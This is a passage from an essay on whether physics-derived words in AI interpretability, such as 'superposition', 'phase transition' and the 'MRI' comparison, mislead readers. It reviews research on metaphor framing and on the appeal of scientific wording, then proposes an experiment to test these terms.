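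He made three requests along with the image. Companies and academics should put more effort into interpretability. Governments should require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. The United States should restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to get interpretability working. He opposed requiring the scans by law because it wasn't yet clear what companies should have to do.

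The MRI comparison fits poorly with that last point, because it suggests a mature instrument that only needs to be pointed at a new patient. Hospitals have used MRI scanners for decades, and doctors know what healthy tissue looks like. The popular press gave the instrument more attention than the qualifications. ZME Science's *We Don't Know How AI Works* put the MRI in its headline and called it a "moonshot goal".

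Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that an MRI detects blood flow and shows which areas of a brain are involved in a task, but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They conclude that Amodei's MRI comparison fits their preferred approach, which studies patterns across many neurons, better than it fits the search for circuits. They are right about how MRI works, but Amodei was comparing what the two tools are for, and a diagnostic test can be useful without following every neuron.

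It is still unclear whether the promised benefits will arrive. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, calls the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested". It recommends interpretability as one layer of defense among several and warns against treating it as a guarantee. A patient who hears interpretability described as an "MRI" for AI may well expect something closer to a guarantee.

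### Can one word change what people want done?

Critics of borrowed words assume that the words affect what readers think. The best-known evidence that a single metaphor can do this comes from *Metaphors We Think With*, in which Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime statistics were the same. When asked what the city should do, 74 percent of the "beast" group suggested measures such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of the "virus" group. The others mostly suggested social reforms. Only 3 percent said the metaphor had influenced their answer, and most pointed to the statistics.

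In follow-up experiments, the gap was about the same, at 71 percent to 54, when the two reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus". The gap disappeared when people instead thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. In another pair of experiments, the metaphor affected what people chose to investigate next if it came in the first sentence of the report, but not if it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret everything after it.

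*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) found the effect again when people chose from a list of measures instead of proposing their own. Other researchers then failed to find it. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers added a version without a metaphor, which called crime a "problem", to test whether either metaphor moved people away from a neutral baseline. They also suspected that other phrases in the original report, such as "defense systems have weakened", reinforced the metaphor, so they removed them from half of the texts.

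None of their four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. After exclusions, the first three had about 250 participants each and the fourth had 1,026. The researchers made the fourth larger because 250 people were enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. They scored answers from 0 for people who preferred two reforms to 2 for people who preferred two enforcement measures. The averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading about crime did change people's views in the two experiments that asked for them beforehand. In the American one, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 after people read the report, whichever version they had.

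Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied with two new experiments in which the metaphors again had an influence. They reported that opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime, and argued that researchers need current data on it to design a fair test. This is a reasonable defense, but it makes the effect look fragile. A metaphor may sometimes nudge people's choices, but the original gap of 18 percentage points is probably not typical.

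The findings are also hard to apply to the physics words. People know what to do about a wild beast, so that metaphor suggests a response, but few know anything about superposition that would suggest what to do about a neural network. "Circuit" and "landscape" are more familiar, and "phase transition" may remind some readers of ice. The nearest technical case that Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention is earlier work on electricity, in which people reasoned differently about current depending on whether they thought of it as flowing water or a teeming crowd. The people most at risk of a false inference may therefore be those who know some physics, such as engineers who advise governments.

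### The appeal of scientific wording

A reader who can't draw inferences from a physics term might still find it impressive. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested something similar with brain science. Participants read good and circular explanations of psychological findings, half of which included a statement about the brain that added nothing to the logic. On a scale from −3 to 3, people with no training in neuroscience rated the circular explanations −0.73 on average without the statement and 0.16 with it. Students in a neuroscience course also preferred explanations with the irrelevant statement, but experts did not.

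Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor extended this in 2016 to other sciences, including physics, chemistry and biology. People preferred explanations that mentioned smaller parts or more basic processes, even when these were irrelevant. They might also prefer an explanation of a chatbot's behavior that mentions circuits, because circuits are smaller parts, whether or not the word reminds them of electricity.

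A science's prestige may not fully explain why its vocabulary persuades people. In 2015 Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reported four experiments with 385 students, in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more appealing than irrelevant information from the "hard" sciences did. If the same holds for AI, which people often compare to a mind, "neuron" may make a weak explanation more convincing than "phase transition" would.

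These studies added whole statements to an explanation, whereas "superposition" is a label for something the explanation has to describe anyway. The label might have a much smaller effect, or none. Research on metaphors for AI doesn't settle this, because it mostly concerns AI as a whole. In 2025, for example, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that the metaphors Americans offered for AI, more than 12,000 in all, helped predict how much people trusted it. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust AI may choose more negative metaphors.

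### Plain words mislead too

A defender of the physics words can reply that the alternatives are no safer. "Mechanistic" is a more ordinary word than "superposition", but Hendrycks and Hiscott object that it suggests clockwork, which scientists can take apart and understand piece by piece. They think AI models are more like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. "Learn" and "neuron" also suggest more than the mathematics contains, and even a claim without technical terms can mislead, such as the claim that AI systems teach themselves.

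An unfamiliar word may have an advantage, because readers can tell that they need a definition. Someone who meets "superposition" for the first time is more likely to look it up than someone who meets "thinking". The advantage disappears when readers already know the word from elsewhere, as almost everyone knows "circuit" and anyone who has read about quantum computers knows "superposition".

This reply works against replacing every borrowed term with an everyday one, but it doesn't rule out describing the finding plainly. "The model represents more concepts than it has neurons" is about as short as a sentence with "superposition" in it, and leaves the reader less to guess. Hendrycks and Hiscott give no evidence that "mechanistic" has misled anyone, either, so their objection needs the same kind of test as the objections to the physics words.

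### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tested how readers understand any of the four physics words, but the design of the crime experiments would adapt well to that purpose. Researchers could write a short news report in which an AI model's score on a hacking test rises from 5 percent to 60 percent between one model size and the next. All participants would see the same numbers. The report's first sentence, where a metaphor is most likely to influence readers, would describe the change as a steep rise in one version and a phase transition in another. A third version would use "phase transition" with a one-line definition, and a fourth would use an invented word, so that researchers could separate the effect of the physics from that of any technical term. They could test "superposition" the same way with a second report.

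Participants would then answer three kinds of question:

- **Comprehension:** Could a test that gives partial credit have shown gradual improvement? Do the numbers show that the next jump will be sharper? For superposition, does inspecting the network change its state?
- **Confidence:** How sure are they of each answer, from 0 to 100?
- **Policy:** Would they require more testing between model sizes, ban larger models, or make no new rule?

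The policy question has no correct answer, so it can only show whether the word changed people's choices. If half of the plain-version readers chose a given policy, detecting a 10-percentage-point change would take about 390 people per version, or roughly 1,600 for all four. Detecting a 5-point change would take about four times as many. The study should include legislative staff and people with some training in physics as well as the general public, since these groups may make different mistakes.

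The critics would have a strong case if the term "phase transition" made readers more confident but no more accurate, or changed which policies they chose. If it had these effects only when left undefined, writers could keep the term and add a line to explain it.
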